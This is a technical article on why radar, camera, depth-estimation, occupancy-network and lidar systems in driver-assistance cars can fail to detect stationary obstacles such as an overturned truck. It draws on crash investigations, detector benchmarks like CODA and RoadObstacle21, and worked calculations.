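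Newer manuals still carry such warnings. Kia's *Limitations of Smart Cruise Control*, from a 2027 manual, lists "Stopped vehicles" among the things the sensor cannot detect. A new Kia may still brake for a stopped car, because manufacturers may warn about situations that their systems can sometimes handle. Tesla once stated in its manual that the system could not detect stationary vehicles. By 2020, according to Scholtes and Eckstein, Tesla had narrowed this to a warning that applied especially above 80 km/h (50 mph) and in cut-outs.

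### Imaging radar

Finer angular resolution would remove much of the reason for the filter. Imaging radar, or 4D radar, measures height as well as distance, horizontal angle and speed. To get a larger antenna array that still fits in a bumper, it treats each pairing of a transmitter and a receiver as one virtual antenna, so 3 transmitters and 4 receivers give up to 12. Keysight's *How Automotive Radars Are Advancing Safety Features* gives resolutions of about 0.5° for imaging radar and 5° for traditional radar. Keysight sells test equipment to the industry, so these figures are probably for good hardware. At 150 metres, 0.5° spans 1.3 metres, which is narrow enough to separate a car in the lane from a barrier beside it.

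Height remains harder for radar to measure. The research radar behind the K-Radar dataset divides 30° of elevation into 37 steps of about 0.8° each, so a sign 2.1° above the road is only two or three steps up. *Weather-Robust Scene Semantics with Vision-Aligned 4D Radar* (2026) calls this resolution coarse and keeps only the strongest signal across all 37 steps, a simplification it describes as standard. That may be sensible for recognising ordinary traffic, but it discards height, the one measurement that separates a truck from the bridge above it.

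Kabuli and Foster instead measured height with an ordinary radar that had two rows of virtual antennas. They compared the signals between the rows and used the radar's own movement to sharpen the image. In a test chamber, they estimated the height of a reflector mounted at 33 centimetres as 33.9, and that of one at 63 centimetres as 62.8. The results are impressive, but the images covered an area of 30 by 30 metres, and the team drove no faster than 20 mph on the road.

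The sharpening is also weakest near the direction of travel, where a stopped truck would be. The angular resolution is λ/(L·sin θ), where λ is the radar's wavelength, *L* is the distance the radar travels while forming the image, and θ is the object's angle from the direction of travel. With *L* at 1 metre, the resolution is about 0.2° for objects directly to the side. For an object 1.5° off the direction of travel, it is about 8°, which is worse than an unsharpened 4° beam, and there is no sharpening straight ahead.

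### Learned radar classifiers

Another approach is to train a neural network to tell stationary objects apart by the pattern of their echoes. People cannot reliably label a car in sparse radar points, so NVIDIA's engineers had people label cars in the much more detailed lidar data and copied the labels onto radar data from the same scenes. The network learned the size, shape and orientation of cars, including stationary ones and those under overpasses. Cvijetic reports "far fewer failures" but gives no numbers, and NVIDIA sells the product.

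Some networks work at an earlier stage of processing, replacing the strength threshold itself. *A Deep Automotive Radar Detector using the RaDelft Dataset* (2024) shows a street scene in which the usual threshold method surrounds a van with a ring of false detections. The learned detector produces a denser picture that preserves the position and shape of most objects.

*4D Radar Perception Algorithms for Autonomous Driving* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reviews the field up to August 2026 and describes R2LDM, a method that produces six to ten times as many points as the radar itself. The extra points are predictions learned from lidar data, so they should be trusted least for shapes that are rare in the training data, such as a truck on its side.

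The SAFERad framework uses the same sensor but filters its data less where a collision would be more dangerous. It calculates the car's path for the next three seconds, scores each radar point by how dangerous a collision there would be, and lifts the strength filter around high-scoring points for the next five scans. Software then groups the points into objects. In one setup, it left out 74.8 percent fewer points on endangered pedestrians and cyclists than it did with a moderate filter.

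That is a large gain, but it applies to parking speeds. Brühl and colleagues also had to bend the car's recorded path towards people, because the dataset contained almost no real emergencies. At the more cautious of their two settings, the score flagged 95 percent of the dangerous points, but fewer than 4 percent of the points it flagged belonged to a person in danger. They could not measure false alarms properly, because the dataset does not distinguish stationary objects from noise. So the experiment did not resolve the trade-off between missed objects and needless braking that it was designed to improve.

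Wu and colleagues also note that echoes are still sparse and that stray reflections still create false objects or hide real ones. They add that radars differ in antennas, thresholds and built-in processing, so a network trained on data from one radar model may fit that model's particular characteristics and do worse on another. A carmaker that changes radar suppliers could therefore have to collect much of its training data again.

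### Tesla's move to cameras alone

Tesla stopped using radar instead. In May 2021 it began delivering the Model 3 and Model Y without radar in North America, as Electrek reported at the time. The Model S and Model X followed in mid-February 2022, according to Nedelea's *After Model 3, Y Tesla Removes Radar From Model S, X* (2022). Tesla also disabled radars it had already installed. Its service bulletin *Disable Front Radar Sensor* says that a software update switched 2021 and 2022 Model S cars to camera data, and instructs technicians to unplug the "unnecessary" sensor.

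Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, argued in April 2021 that cameras deliver several orders of magnitude more data per second than radar. Radar therefore had to improve the overall signal enough to justify the complexity of integrating it, and better vision software would leave it "far behind", he wrote in a post reproduced in Engadget's *Tesla starts phasing out radar sensors in favor of vision-only Autopilot*. Tesla also reasoned that roads are built for people, who drive by sight (Electrek, 2022).

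In August 2025 Musk made the stronger claim that radar and lidar make cars less safe. If they disagree with the cameras, he asked, "which one wins?" In the same post, which Teslarati printed, he claimed that this was why driverless cars from Waymo, Google's sister company, could not drive on highways. Futurism pointed out that Waymo had been testing on highways in Phoenix since 2024, with an employee behind the wheel.

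Musk's question is fair for stationary objects. Where emergency braking requires the camera and radar to agree, as it did at Delray Beach, a miss by either can prevent it. Suppose (with invented figures) that a camera recognises 90 of 100 stopped trucks and the radar confirms 60 of those 90. A car that requires agreement would brake for 60 trucks, while a car that uses only the camera would brake for 90. But the camera-only car would also brake for some false alarms that the radar would have rejected. Engineers can instead let one sensor trigger the brakes when its confidence is very high, and they would have more reason to trust a radar that measures height well.

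The first objections were about missing evidence. NHTSA removed the check marks for forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking from the radar-less Model 3 and Model Y on its website. Krisher (2021), in *Consumer Reports yanks safety ratings from some Tesla models*, reported that Consumer Reports then withdrew its "Top Pick" status and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety withdrew its highest award. None of the three had shown that the new system performed worse, and the institute said it would test it. Tesla was also cautious at first, limiting Autosteer on these cars to 75 mph with a longer following distance. It kept the speed limit until May 2022.

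Tesla later claimed that the camera-only Model 3 and Model Y had kept or improved their active-safety ratings, according to Thubron in *Tesla is dropping ultrasonic sensors from new vehicles*. InsideEVs' *Elon Musk Overruled Tesla Engineers Who Said Removing Radar Would Be Problematic* quotes a *Washington Post* report in which former employees said some engineers were "aghast" at the removal of radar and tried to change Musk's mind. The newspaper interviewed nearly a dozen former employees, test drivers, safety officials and other experts, several of them anonymous, and reported that crashes and near misses rose after the removal. The quoted account gives no figures. Ratings could have held steady or improved even as crashes rose, because staged tests leave out some situations in which a car can fail. A fair comparison would need crash rates per mile for otherwise similar Teslas with and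 without radar, on the same kinds of road.

Tesla still relied on cameras in October 2026, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*. These cars have no radar data to check the camera image against, so they have to recognise a stopped truck from the image alone.

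## Why cameras fail to recognise an overturned truck

Most driver-assistance systems send the camera image to an object detector, a neural network that draws boxes around objects and labels them. The detector can miss a truck on its side even when the truck fills much of the image, because nearly all the trucks in its training images were upright.

### How a detector learns and scores

Before training, people draw a box around each object in recorded pictures and pick its category from a fixed list, such as car, truck, pedestrian and cyclist. The network predicts its own boxes for the same pictures, each with a score for every category. One-stage detectors score boxes at every position in the picture. Two-stage detectors first find regions likely to contain an object of any kind, then score only those regions.

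Training software matches the network's boxes to the hand-drawn ones by their overlap, known as intersection over union:

IoU = area inside both boxes / area inside either box

Typically, a box counts as a truck if its overlap with a hand-drawn truck is at least 0.5. A box that overlaps no hand-drawn rectangle counts as background. The software then calculates a penalty for each box,

loss = −ln(*p*)

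where *p* is the score the network gave to the correct answer. A score of 0.9 costs 0.1, and a score of 0.01 costs 4.6. The software adjusts the network's internal weights slightly to reduce the total loss, and repeats this for millions of boxes.

In the car, the network scores each new picture in the same way, but there are no hand-drawn rectangles to compare it with. The software keeps a box only if its best category reaches a confidence cut-off. In many detectors the scores for one box, including background, add up to 1. These invented scores show how a truck can drop out:

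| Category | Rear of an upright truck | Roof of an overturned truck |
|---|---|---|
| Truck | 0.93 | 0.22 |
| Car | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Pedestrian | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Cyclist | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Background | 0.04 | 0.70 |

"Truck" still scores highest of the four categories for the roof. But the score is below the cut-off of 0.5, so the software deletes the box, and the rest of the system receives the same output as for an empty road.

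The detector gives the roof of an overturned truck its highest score as background because large pale rectangles without wheels or lamps are usually walls, signs or buildings, which are treated as background in training. The truck's underside, with its axles and pipes, resembles very little in the training images. A closed-set detector can report only the categories on its list, so it cannot report a large object of unknown kind. A confidence cut-off of 0.2 would keep the roof as a detection, but it would also keep many walls and signs, each of which could cause phantom braking.

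Confidence scores can also drop for a vehicle in a normal position. *PaniCar* (2025) found that flashing emergency lights lowered detectors' confidence in some video frames, mainly in the dark, until the detectors no longer detected objects.

### Categories and labelling rules

Carmakers rarely publish the object categories their systems use, but public driving datasets give an idea of them. SODA10M has six categories: pedestrian, cyclist, car, truck, tram and tricycle. Waymo's dataset puts all recognisable vehicles into a single category. BDD100K has a longer list, but no list covers everything that can lie in a road.

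An overturned truck presumably belongs under "truck" or "vehicle" in all of these, but the person labelling has to decide whether a dark shape on its side is a recognisable vehicle. Some datasets also have a leftover category, such as "misc" in the German dataset KITTI. If the labeller leaves the truck out, the picture harms training, because the software treats the region as background and penalises the network for any truck score it gives there.

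Li, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *CODA*, measured how well detectors detect unusual objects, and gave an overturned truck on a highway as an example of an object that detectors may miss. They collected 1,500 real driving scenes with 5,937 corner cases. Each corner case was an object that blocked the car's path or was about to, and that was either outside the common categories or an unusual example of one of them.

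The researchers ran these scenes through detectors trained in the ordinary way on SODA10M, BDD100K or Waymo data. Their main measure was average recall, the share of labelled objects the detector finds, averaged over increasingly strict requirements for how closely its box must overlap the labelled one. The best detector scored 12.8 percent, compared with 40.4 percent on ordinary scenes from the dataset it had trained on. The strict requirements matter little for braking, since a car can stop for a truck whose box is slightly off. At the loosest requirement, an overlap of 0.5, the best score was 25.2 percent.

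More than 90 percent of the corner cases fall outside the common categories, and most are traffic cones and barriers. An overturned truck is closer to the rest, which are unusual examples of common categories. The best detector found only 63 percent of these, even at the loosest overlap threshold.

These figures probably overstate how often a good detector fails. For the largest part of CODA, Li and colleagues used a trained detector to remove the objects it recognised, which left the harder ones. The detectors were also tested in countries and on streets they had not been trained on, and they were modest in size even for 2022. The results do not include a separate figure for overturned trucks.

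### An object outside the design: Mountain View

On March 23, 2018, at 9:27 a.m., a Tesla Model X on Autopilot hit a crash attenuator on US Highway 101 in Mountain View, California. The attenuator, a cushion that telescopes to absorb the impact of a car, stood in front of a concrete barrier between the highway and a left-hand exit. NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) reconstructs the ten seconds before the crash from the car's log.

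The Tesla was following another car at about 65 mph. Autosteer turned left 5.9 seconds and 560 feet (171 metres) before the impact, out of the lane and into the paved triangle that separates the highway from the exit. The paint on one side of the triangle had worn away, and Tesla's engineers thought the software had probably lost the lane or followed the stronger line. The car ahead stayed in its lane. Two seconds later, 375 feet (114 metres) from the attenuator, cruise control no longer detected a vehicle ahead and began to accelerate from 61.9 mph towards the set speed of 75 mph.

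The car hit the attenuator at 70.8 mph. It gave no collision warning, and neither emergency braking nor the driver slowed it. The 38-year-old driver died in hospital. The NTSB considers a game running on his phone the most likely reason he did not react. An earlier crash had crushed the attenuator, and the board thinks he would probably have survived if the state had repaired it in time.

Steering and collision avoidance both failed here. The steering error took the car out of its lane, but the car still had room to stop. From 62 mph, full braking at 9 m/s² takes about 43 metres, and the attenuator was 114 metres away in clear weather. No vehicle stood in between, only some traffic cones and a plastic barricade lying in the car's path. According to the NTSB, the collision avoidance systems "were not designed to, and did not, detect" the attenuator. Like most manufacturers, Tesla had designed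 its systems to recognise vehicles.

In this crash, the system did not detect the attenuator because it was not designed to detect such objects. Rarity does not explain the failure, since attenuators are ordinary roadside equipment and Tesla could easily have collected pictures of them. Failure to detect an overturned truck is harder to explain, because the system is designed to detect trucks and is supposed to brake for them.

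### How many overturned trucks are in a million frames

Engineers use the term "long tail" for the many situations that each appear rarely in training data. A rough calculation shows how rare an overturned truck might be. Suppose a car drives for an hour a day, comes upon an overturned truck on its own side of the road once in ten years, and has the truck in view, large enough to recognise, for ten seconds. These figures are guesses.

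Ten years of driving is then 3,650 hours, or about 13 million seconds, and the truck is in the picture for ten of them. A million frames picked at random from such driving would hold on average

1,000,000 × 10 / 13,140,000 ≈ 0.8

frames with an overturned truck. The chance that they hold none at all is about 47 percent. If cars came upon such trucks every year instead of every ten, the million frames would hold about eight.

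Doubling the collection to two million frames adds, on average, less than one more picture of an overturned truck. Keeping every frame of an encounter does not help much either. Ten seconds of video at 30 frames per second gives 300 pictures, but they all show the same truck in the same light and from nearly the same direction. The network needs pictures of many different overturned trucks, some with the roof towards the camera and some with the underside, by day and by night.

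Training also gives little weight to rare objects. Suppose each of the million frames holds five cars and one frame holds an overturned truck, which the network scores at 0.01. Learning to recognise that truck would lower the total loss by about 4.5, roughly as much as lowering the loss on each of the five million cars by one millionth. Because of this class imbalance, a network can do very well on average while failing on an object that appears only once in training.

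Engineers can show a network rare pictures more often during training or increase the penalty for getting them wrong. RetinaNet, a detector in the CODA test, multiplies each loss by (1 − *p*)², where *p* is the box's score, so a box with a score of 0.01 keeps almost all of its loss and a box with a score of 0.9 keeps only a hundredth. RetinaNet also had the best overall result, at 12.8 percent. But Li and colleagues suspect that it did well partly because it proposes more boxes, averaging 86 per picture in one comparison against 21 for Cascade R-CNN. When they allowed each detector only ten boxes per picture, both scored around 5 percent. Weighting also cannot teach a network what the underside of a truck looks like if the training pictures show only the roof.

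### Familiar objects in unusual poses

In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) tested how a neural network classifies familiar objects in unfamiliar positions. They used 3D computer models of 30 objects from road traffic, 20 of them vehicles, including a school bus and a fire truck. They made pictures of each object against a plain background and gave them to Inception-v3, a Google image classifier that assigns each whole picture to one of 1,000 categories.

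The network correctly identified 83 percent of the pictures showing objects in normal upright views, slightly more than for real photographs, so the drawings were realistic enough. The researchers then rotated the objects at random in all three directions and moved them around the picture. For the median object, the network was right in only 3.09 percent of these poses. Tilting an object forward or backward by about 8° from a correctly identified pose could be enough to cause an error. Changing the lighting made little difference.

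The classifier's median confidence was 0.21 when it was wrong and 0.41 when it was right. A detector with similar scores would miss many objects in unusual poses because their scores would fall below its confidence cut-off. But the classifier gave some wrong answers with high confidence. The researchers gave a sample of those pictures to YOLOv3, a detector trained on a different set of photographs, and it also got 75.5 percent of them wrong.

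The 3.09 percent figure comes from random poses, which include objects far away, partly out of the picture or pointing straight up. A truck after a crash lies in one of a few positions, so the figure is not the chance of recognising an overturned truck in 2018. But the failures were spread fairly evenly across the whole range of rotations, so a truck on its side cannot be assumed to be an exception.

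Bigger networks did much better. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022) reports that very large networks trained on hundreds of millions of pictures or more were quite robust. The best of the 37 networks tested, a version of EfficientNet, failed on 14.5 percent of random poses. Networks did worst when the object was turned 90° from its normal position, as a truck on its side is.

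Engineers often rotate training pictures to prepare a network for odd angles. This worked for objects rotated within the plane of the picture, such as a truck on its side seen from directly behind, but not for rotations that bring a new side of the object into view. Rotating a photograph of the back of a truck never shows its roof, which is the side that faced the traffic in the Taiwan crash.

Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) gave people and neural networks the same test in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*. The test used 147 pictures made from 3D models of 51 objects, with the object upright in about a third of them. Each picture came with two names to choose between. The 24 human participants answered once with no time limit and once after seeing the picture for either 40 or 150 milliseconds.

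| | Upright, % correct | Rotated, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0 | 98.9 |
| People, 150 ms | 98.0 | 88.4 |
| People, 40 ms | 90.2 | 69.8 |
| Five vision networks, average | 99.6 | 67.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 97.7 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 84.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1 | 62.5 |

Random guessing would get 50 percent correct. If the vision networks guessed whenever they failed to recognise an object, their score of 67.1 percent means they recognised only about a third of the rotated objects. The last three rows are vision-language models, which take pictures and text as input and answer in words. Gemini did almost as well as people, so the weakness is not inherent to neural networks.

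The test was somewhat unfair to the networks, because the researchers chose nearly half of the rotated pictures because EfficientNet had misclassified them. On the other half, the five vision networks averaged 80 percent, still well below people. The networks also made different kinds of errors from people. All of them mistook a rotated stretcher for a matchstick, probably because of its thin legs, while most people recognised it even after a 40-millisecond glimpse. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that people rely more on an object's overall structure and networks on its details. If that is right, a truck that has lost its usual details (lamps, number plate, wheels on the road) is particularly hard for a network to recognise.

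Several generations of vision-language models have come out since. Tests from 2026 show that they still struggle with rotation, but mostly in tasks a car does not need to perform. In *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026), twelve models noticed in 87.8 percent of cases that an object had turned. They correctly judged how the angle compared with 90° in 37.9 percent of cases, hardly better than guessing, while people did so in 93.3 percent.

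*4MT-VLM* (2026) tested whether models could identify the same scene from another viewpoint, a task where guessing would be right 25 percent of the time. When the viewpoint moved by 45° or more, none of the fourteen open-weight models scored above 31 percent. Larger models did better only when the viewpoint stayed the same. GPT-5.6 Luna, a closed model from OpenAI, reached 75 percent. *Readable Yet Unpredictable* (2026) found that many models could read text in a rotated picture but could almost never predict how the text in an upright picture would read after rotation.

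A car needs to recognise what is in front of it, not work out how far it has turned. The 2026 recognition results are fairly encouraging, although none of these three tests required a model to name an overturned vehicle. *GPT-4V as Traffic Assistant* (2024) gives a closer example, in which OpenAI's model correctly described a van that had tipped onto its side in a traffic picture. But this is a single worked example, so it gives no error rate.

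### What test pictures leave out

Failures on the road could be rarer or more common than in these experiments. Some naming errors do not matter for braking. If the network calls a fire truck a school bus, a classification test counts an error, but the car should brake for both. However, a detector must first find the object in a picture full of other things, which could make failures more common. The pose experiments showed the object alone against an empty background.

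The car also records video, so the detector gets many chances to spot an obstacle. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) gives the example of a stopped car ahead. In the example, the tracking software keeps a detected object in memory until the detector misses it nine times in a row, and a crash follows after five more misses. If the detector missed the stopped car in 30 percent of frames, independently each time, the chance of missing it in a given run of 14 frames would be 0.3¹⁴, or about one in 20 million.

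Misses in successive frames are not independent, because an overturned truck has the same odd shape in every frame. A network that fails on one frame will probably fail on the next. In the extreme case, the network misses the same 30 percent of overturned trucks in every frame, so the chance of missing a truck 14 times in a row is also 30 percent. The tracker then cannot help, because the detector has not found an object for it to track. Real systems fall somewhere between this case and full independence, and tests on single images cannot show where.

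Speed is another difference. With no time limit, people took an average of two seconds to answer, during which a car at 70 mph travels 63 metres. A driver usually has longer, because a truck across the road is visible from far away. A large vision-language model can also be slow to answer, and it needs far more computing power than the detector in an ordinary car, so Gemini's good result does not carry over to a 2024 production car.

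### Collecting the rare cases

A carmaker with many cars on the road can search for rare events instead of waiting for them to appear in a random sample. Under the assumptions above, a million cars would come upon about 270 overturned trucks a day, or 100,000 a year. Rarity would then be less of a problem than finding the few seconds that show each truck in a million hours of driving a day, because the software in the car fails to recognise overturned trucks.

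A driver who brakes hard or swerves when the system has reported nothing may have avoided something it missed. Disagreement between sensors is another sign, and Li and colleagues used it to search the ONCE dataset, a million scenes from Chinese cities. Their software grouped lidar points above the ground into solid objects and marked each one on the camera image. It then removed anything a second network classified as background, such as buildings, walls and vegetation, and anything a detector already recognised as a common object. This left solid objects near the car that the detector had not recognised.

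This cut the number of scenes that people had to check by about 90 percent. They kept 1,057 of the million. The method might miss some overturned trucks, since the second network could easily misclassify a flat white roof as a wall. But in the KITTI scenes, which the researchers had selected without this method, it found 44.9 percent of large objects at an overlap of 0.5, while Faster R-CNN, a standard detector, found 8.3 percent.

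Vision-language models may make the search easier. Recorded video doesn't have to be processed in real time, so a company can use a large model to find scenes that match a plain-language description. Li and colleagues used CLIP, an early model of this type, to suggest labels for CODA, and people then checked the labels.

Synthetic scenes are another source of training images. An engineer can place a 3D truck on its side in a virtual road and draw it from every angle, at any hour and in any weather. Alcorn and colleagues tried a simple version, adding pictures of their 30 objects in difficult poses to the training data of AlexNet, an older classifier. Its error rate on new poses of those objects fell from 99.67 to 6.7 percent, but on seven other objects from the same categories it fell only from 99.81 to 89.2 percent. Little of what the network learned carried over to other objects of the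 same kind. However, the training used only about one 3D model per category, and thousands of different trucks might give a much better result.

Longer category lists also help a little. Faster R-CNN found 10.7 percent of CODA's corner cases after training on BDD100K and 6.8 percent after training on either of the other two datasets. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to BDD100K's longer list, although the datasets also differ in where their pictures come from. Two methods designed to learn from very few pictures were given one example of each of CODA's 34 categories, but they found only around 10 percent of the objects, even under the loosest overlap requirement.

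The main objection to this is that the list of rare objects never ends. Li and colleagues agree that nobody can label every kind of object that might appear on a road, and note that the categories in CODA roughly follow Zipf's law, by which the second most common kind appears half as often as the most common, the third a third as often, and so on. If there were 10,000 kinds of rare obstacle with frequencies like these, training on the 100 most common would cover 53 percent of encounters. Training on the next 900 would take nine times the work and raise coverage to 76 percent, less than half the gain from the first 100.

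This is a good argument against relying on data alone, but a weak excuse for missing an overturned truck. Trucks tip over often enough that a large fleet should record many examples, and the Taiwan crash made the problem public in 2020. For obstacles nobody thought to list, the car needs a way to detect that something solid is in the road without identifying it.

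## Detecting an obstacle without recognising it

To stop for a truck on its side, a car only has to detect that something solid is blocking the lane ahead and estimate how far away it is. Software can do this using a single image, two cameras, successive video frames or lidar, or with a neural network that predicts which parts of the surrounding space are occupied. None of these methods has to classify the object, but most still rely on assumptions about how objects look or how they stand on the road.

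### Distance from a single picture

A monocular depth network takes one picture and outputs a distance for every pixel, using cues it has learned. One cue is apparent size. If *H* is an object's real height, *p* its height in the picture in pixels, and *f* the camera's focal length (also in pixels), the distance is

Z = f·H/p

Software can measure *p* but has to use an assumed value for *H*. A trailer about 4 metres tall on its wheels is only about 2.6 metres tall on its side, because its width has become its height. A network that uses 4 metres for *H* will overestimate the distance by 54 percent. A car travelling at 70 mph that began full braking at an estimated 54 metres would actually be 35 metres from the truck, and would hit it at about 42 mph.

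Another cue is the point where the object touches the road. If the camera is at height *Y* and the contact point appears *y* pixels below the horizon, then

Z = f·Y/y

This method works for an object of any size or kind, but it assumes that the road is flat, the camera's tilt is known and the object rests on the ground. From a camera 1.4 metres up, a contact point 100 metres away is only 0.8° below the horizon. If a bump tips the camera by 0.2° and the software does not correct for it, the estimated distance becomes 80 or 133 metres, depending on the direction of the tilt.

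This cue should suit a truck on its side, because the truck rests on the ground. It suits a crossing trailer less well. The lower edge of the Delray Beach trailer was 1.1 metres above the road, only 0.3 metres below a camera mounted at 1.4 metres. Software that mistook this edge for the contact point would multiply the distance by 1.4/0.3, so it would place a trailer 50 metres away at 233 metres.

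Van Dijk and de Croon (2019), in *How do neural networks see depth in single images?*, tested which cue a network uses to judge distance. They pasted cut-out cars into test pictures for MonoDepth, a network trained on the KITTI dataset. When they moved a car up the picture and shrank it to match, MonoDepth estimated the distance well. When they moved the car without shrinking it, the estimates were slightly too long and more scattered. When they shrank the car but left its point of contact with the ground in place, the estimated distance did not change.

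So the 54 percent error would not apply to a network like MonoDepth, which does not use apparent size. But MonoDepth corrected for only 60 to 71 percent of a change in the camera's pitch, and its depth map showed flat road where a fridge and a dog had been pasted into the image. Adding a dark shadow underneath made both appear, although the fridge appeared only up to the gap between its doors. When the bottom edge of a car was erased, the depth map showed two thin objects where the car's sides had been. A trailer might cause a similar error, because most of its lower edge is well above the road.

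This result comes from one older network and one dataset, as van Dijk and de Croon point out. *Towards Explainability in Monocular Depth Estimation* (2023) later tested whether newer depth networks use the apparent-size cue, and *DepthCues* (2024) has separate tasks for six cues, including size, perspective, shadow and height in the picture. Both examine research models rather than a carmaker's software, so it is still unknown which cues a production car relies on.

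### Two cameras, or one camera that moves

A stereo system compares two pictures taken at the same instant by cameras a known distance apart. A nearby object shifts more between the pictures than a distant one. With the cameras *B* metres apart and a shift of *d* pixels,

Z = f·B/d

No assumption about the object enters the formula. Its weakness is range, because a small error in *d* causes a distance error that grows with the square of the distance. Pinggera, Ramos and colleagues (2016), in *Lost and Found*, used cameras 21 centimetres apart with a focal length of 2,300 pixels. An error of a quarter of a pixel, chosen here as an example, would have these effects on such a system:

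| True distance | Shift between pictures | Error in distance |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 24 px | 0.2 m |
| 54 m | 8.9 px | 1.5 m |
| 100 m | 4.8 px | 5 m |
| 180 m | 2.7 px | 17 m |

An error of 5 metres at 100 metres is tolerable for braking, but the software also has to separate the object from the road. Pinggera and colleagues, most of them at the carmaker Daimler, did this by testing whether a surface lying roughly flat or one standing roughly upright better explained how each small patch of the picture differed between the two cameras. Their software detected both stationary and moving obstacles, including objects only 5 centimetres high at 20 metres.

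The method produces a result only where the patch has enough texture to match, and a blank white truck roof has little texture except at its edges. On difficult test roads, the method covered about 40 percent of the average obstacle's area and produced about three false detections per frame. A car could not brake for each of those, so the detections would need further filtering.

One moving camera can replace two, because successive frames show the scene from different places. As the car approaches a stationary object, the object grows in the picture, and

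time to collision = p / (growth of p per second)

The calculation doesn't use the truck's real height, so a truck on its side gives the same answer as an upright one. In an image from Pinggera's camera, an overturned trailer 100 metres away is about 60 pixels tall. At 70 mph it grows by half a pixel in 1/36 of a second, which is too little to measure reliably. It grows by 5 pixels in a quarter of a second, so a one-pixel error in measuring that growth would make the time to collision wrong by about 20 percent.

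Points close to the direction of travel barely move between frames, so a small object straight ahead is the hardest to detect. Something 15 centimetres high at 100 metres is 3.5 pixels tall and grows by less than a third of a pixel in that quarter-second. A crossing truck causes a different problem, because the software has to separate the truck's movement from the car's.

### Occupancy networks

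Occupancy networks combine such cues from many pictures to predict which parts of the space around the car are filled. Tesla's is the best-known version in cars on the road. Ashok Elluswamy of the company's Autopilot team described it at a computer vision conference in June 2022. Elluswamy (2022), in *[CVPR'22 WAD] Keynote*, explained that Tesla had begun by labelling each pixel as drivable or not. But a few pixels near the horizon cover a long stretch of road, so small errors there had large effects. Depth maps looked good close to the car, but further away their points were inconsistent and straight walls looked wavy.

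The occupancy network takes video from eight cameras and uses no radar or lidar. The software corrects each image for differences between individual cars and extracts visual features from it. For each position in a coarse 3D grid around the car, the network then gathers the relevant features from all the cameras and several moments in time. It turns the result into a finer grid of cubes called voxels.

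The output for each voxel is a probability that something fills it and an estimate of how that object is moving. Without the motion estimate, the car would treat the space filled by the vehicle ahead as a stationary obstacle and slow down for it. Elluswamy said the computation takes under 10 milliseconds.

Tesla first intended the occupancy network only for walls, trees and other fixed objects, and used a separate network for vehicles. Then a test car stopped behind a pickup truck that looked like a fence. The vehicle network recognised the pickup while the truck was moving, but after several minutes at a traffic light it no longer classified the truck as a moving object. Tesla then made the occupancy network cover both moving and stationary objects, so that no object would be missed by both networks.

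Occupancy prediction seems well suited to detecting an overturned truck, and the technology site 42HOW (2022) gives a white overturned truck as an example of a problem it should solve. The side of a truck is a large upright surface like a wall, so training examples of walls can help the network detect it. The same resemblance makes an ordinary detector less likely to recognise the truck.

However, the network still predicts each voxel's probability from what it learned in training, and it still estimates distance from camera images. It can give a filled voxel a low probability if the surface is blank, dark, or unlike anything in training. Part of the training relies on 3D scenes that Tesla reconstructs from its customers' drives, and Elluswamy described how glare, dirt and raindrops spoil those reconstructions. He showed impressive clips but no error rates. Researchers have published measurements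 and designs for academic versions. The design in *Scene as Occupancy* (2023), for example, first builds a flat map of the surroundings from above and then recovers the height. Results from these versions don't establish how well Tesla's network performs, because the cameras, training data and networks differ.

### Lidar

Lidar sends out short pulses of laser light and times the echoes. Each echo gives a point with a measured position in three dimensions. Software can remove the points that fit the road surface and group the rest into clusters. A cluster 2.6 metres high in the lane is an obstacle even if no network can classify it. Darkness makes no difference because the sensor supplies its own light.

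The number of points on an object falls with the square of its distance. For a lidar with beams 0.1° apart in both directions (an assumed figure), simple geometry gives:

| Object | Points at 54 m | Points at 100 m | Points at 180 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overturned truck, 2.6 m high and 7 m long | 2,050 | 600 | 180 |
| Debris, 15 cm high and 1 m wide | 17 | 5 | 1 or 2 |

The truck is easy to find even at 180 metres, but the debris is not, because a few points just above the road could also be a bump or measurement noise. Measurements on real objects follow the same pattern. In *MR-LiDAR* (2026), which used a roadside lidar, a bicycle at 20 metres returned about as many points as a car at 40. Some sensors also return fewer points than expected from their beam spacing. In *LIBRE* (2020), only the best models came close to the expected number.

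Lidar detects dark objects only at shorter distances because they reflect less light. *Physical LiDAR Simulation in Real-Time Engine* (2022) uses a simple model in which the reflectance needed for detection rises in proportion to distance. If a sensor in this model can just detect a surface that reflects 10 percent of the light at 200 metres, it can detect one that reflects 5 percent only up to 100 metres. Lidar can also miss shiny surfaces, because they reflect the pulse away from the sensor like a mirror. *A Hybrid mmWave and Camera System for Long-Range Depth Imaging* (2021) suggests this explanation for some of the echoes missing from its tests. A polished tank trailer at an angle could therefore return fewer points than a dirty one.

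### Benchmarks for unknown obstacles

Pinggera and colleagues also published the data they had tested on, the Lost and Found dataset. It has 112 stereo videos showing 37 kinds of object on the road, including a pallet, a tyre and a toy car. Nine of the objects in the test videos do not appear in the training videos.

*SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) introduced a more varied test. Its obstacle part, RoadObstacle21, has 327 pictures with 388 obstacles of 31 kinds, such as stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps. The labels are secret, so researchers have to submit their results for scoring and cannot tune a method to the answers.

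Most of the methods tested start from a network that assigns every pixel to a known category, and then look for pixels that fit none of them. These are three of the 2021 results on RoadObstacle21, at the loosest overlap the researchers used:

| Method | Obstacles missed, of 388 | False alarms in 327 pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Flag pixels with low confidence (maximum softmax) | 255 (66%) | 1,494 |
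| Redraw the area as empty road and compare (road inpainting) | 79 (20%) | 580 |
| Train the network to be unsure about unfamiliar objects (maximized entropy) | 136 (35%) | 151 |

Maximized entropy had the best overall score, yet it missed a third of the obstacles and raised a false alarm in nearly half the pictures. Road inpainting missed far fewer obstacles but raised almost four times as many false alarms.

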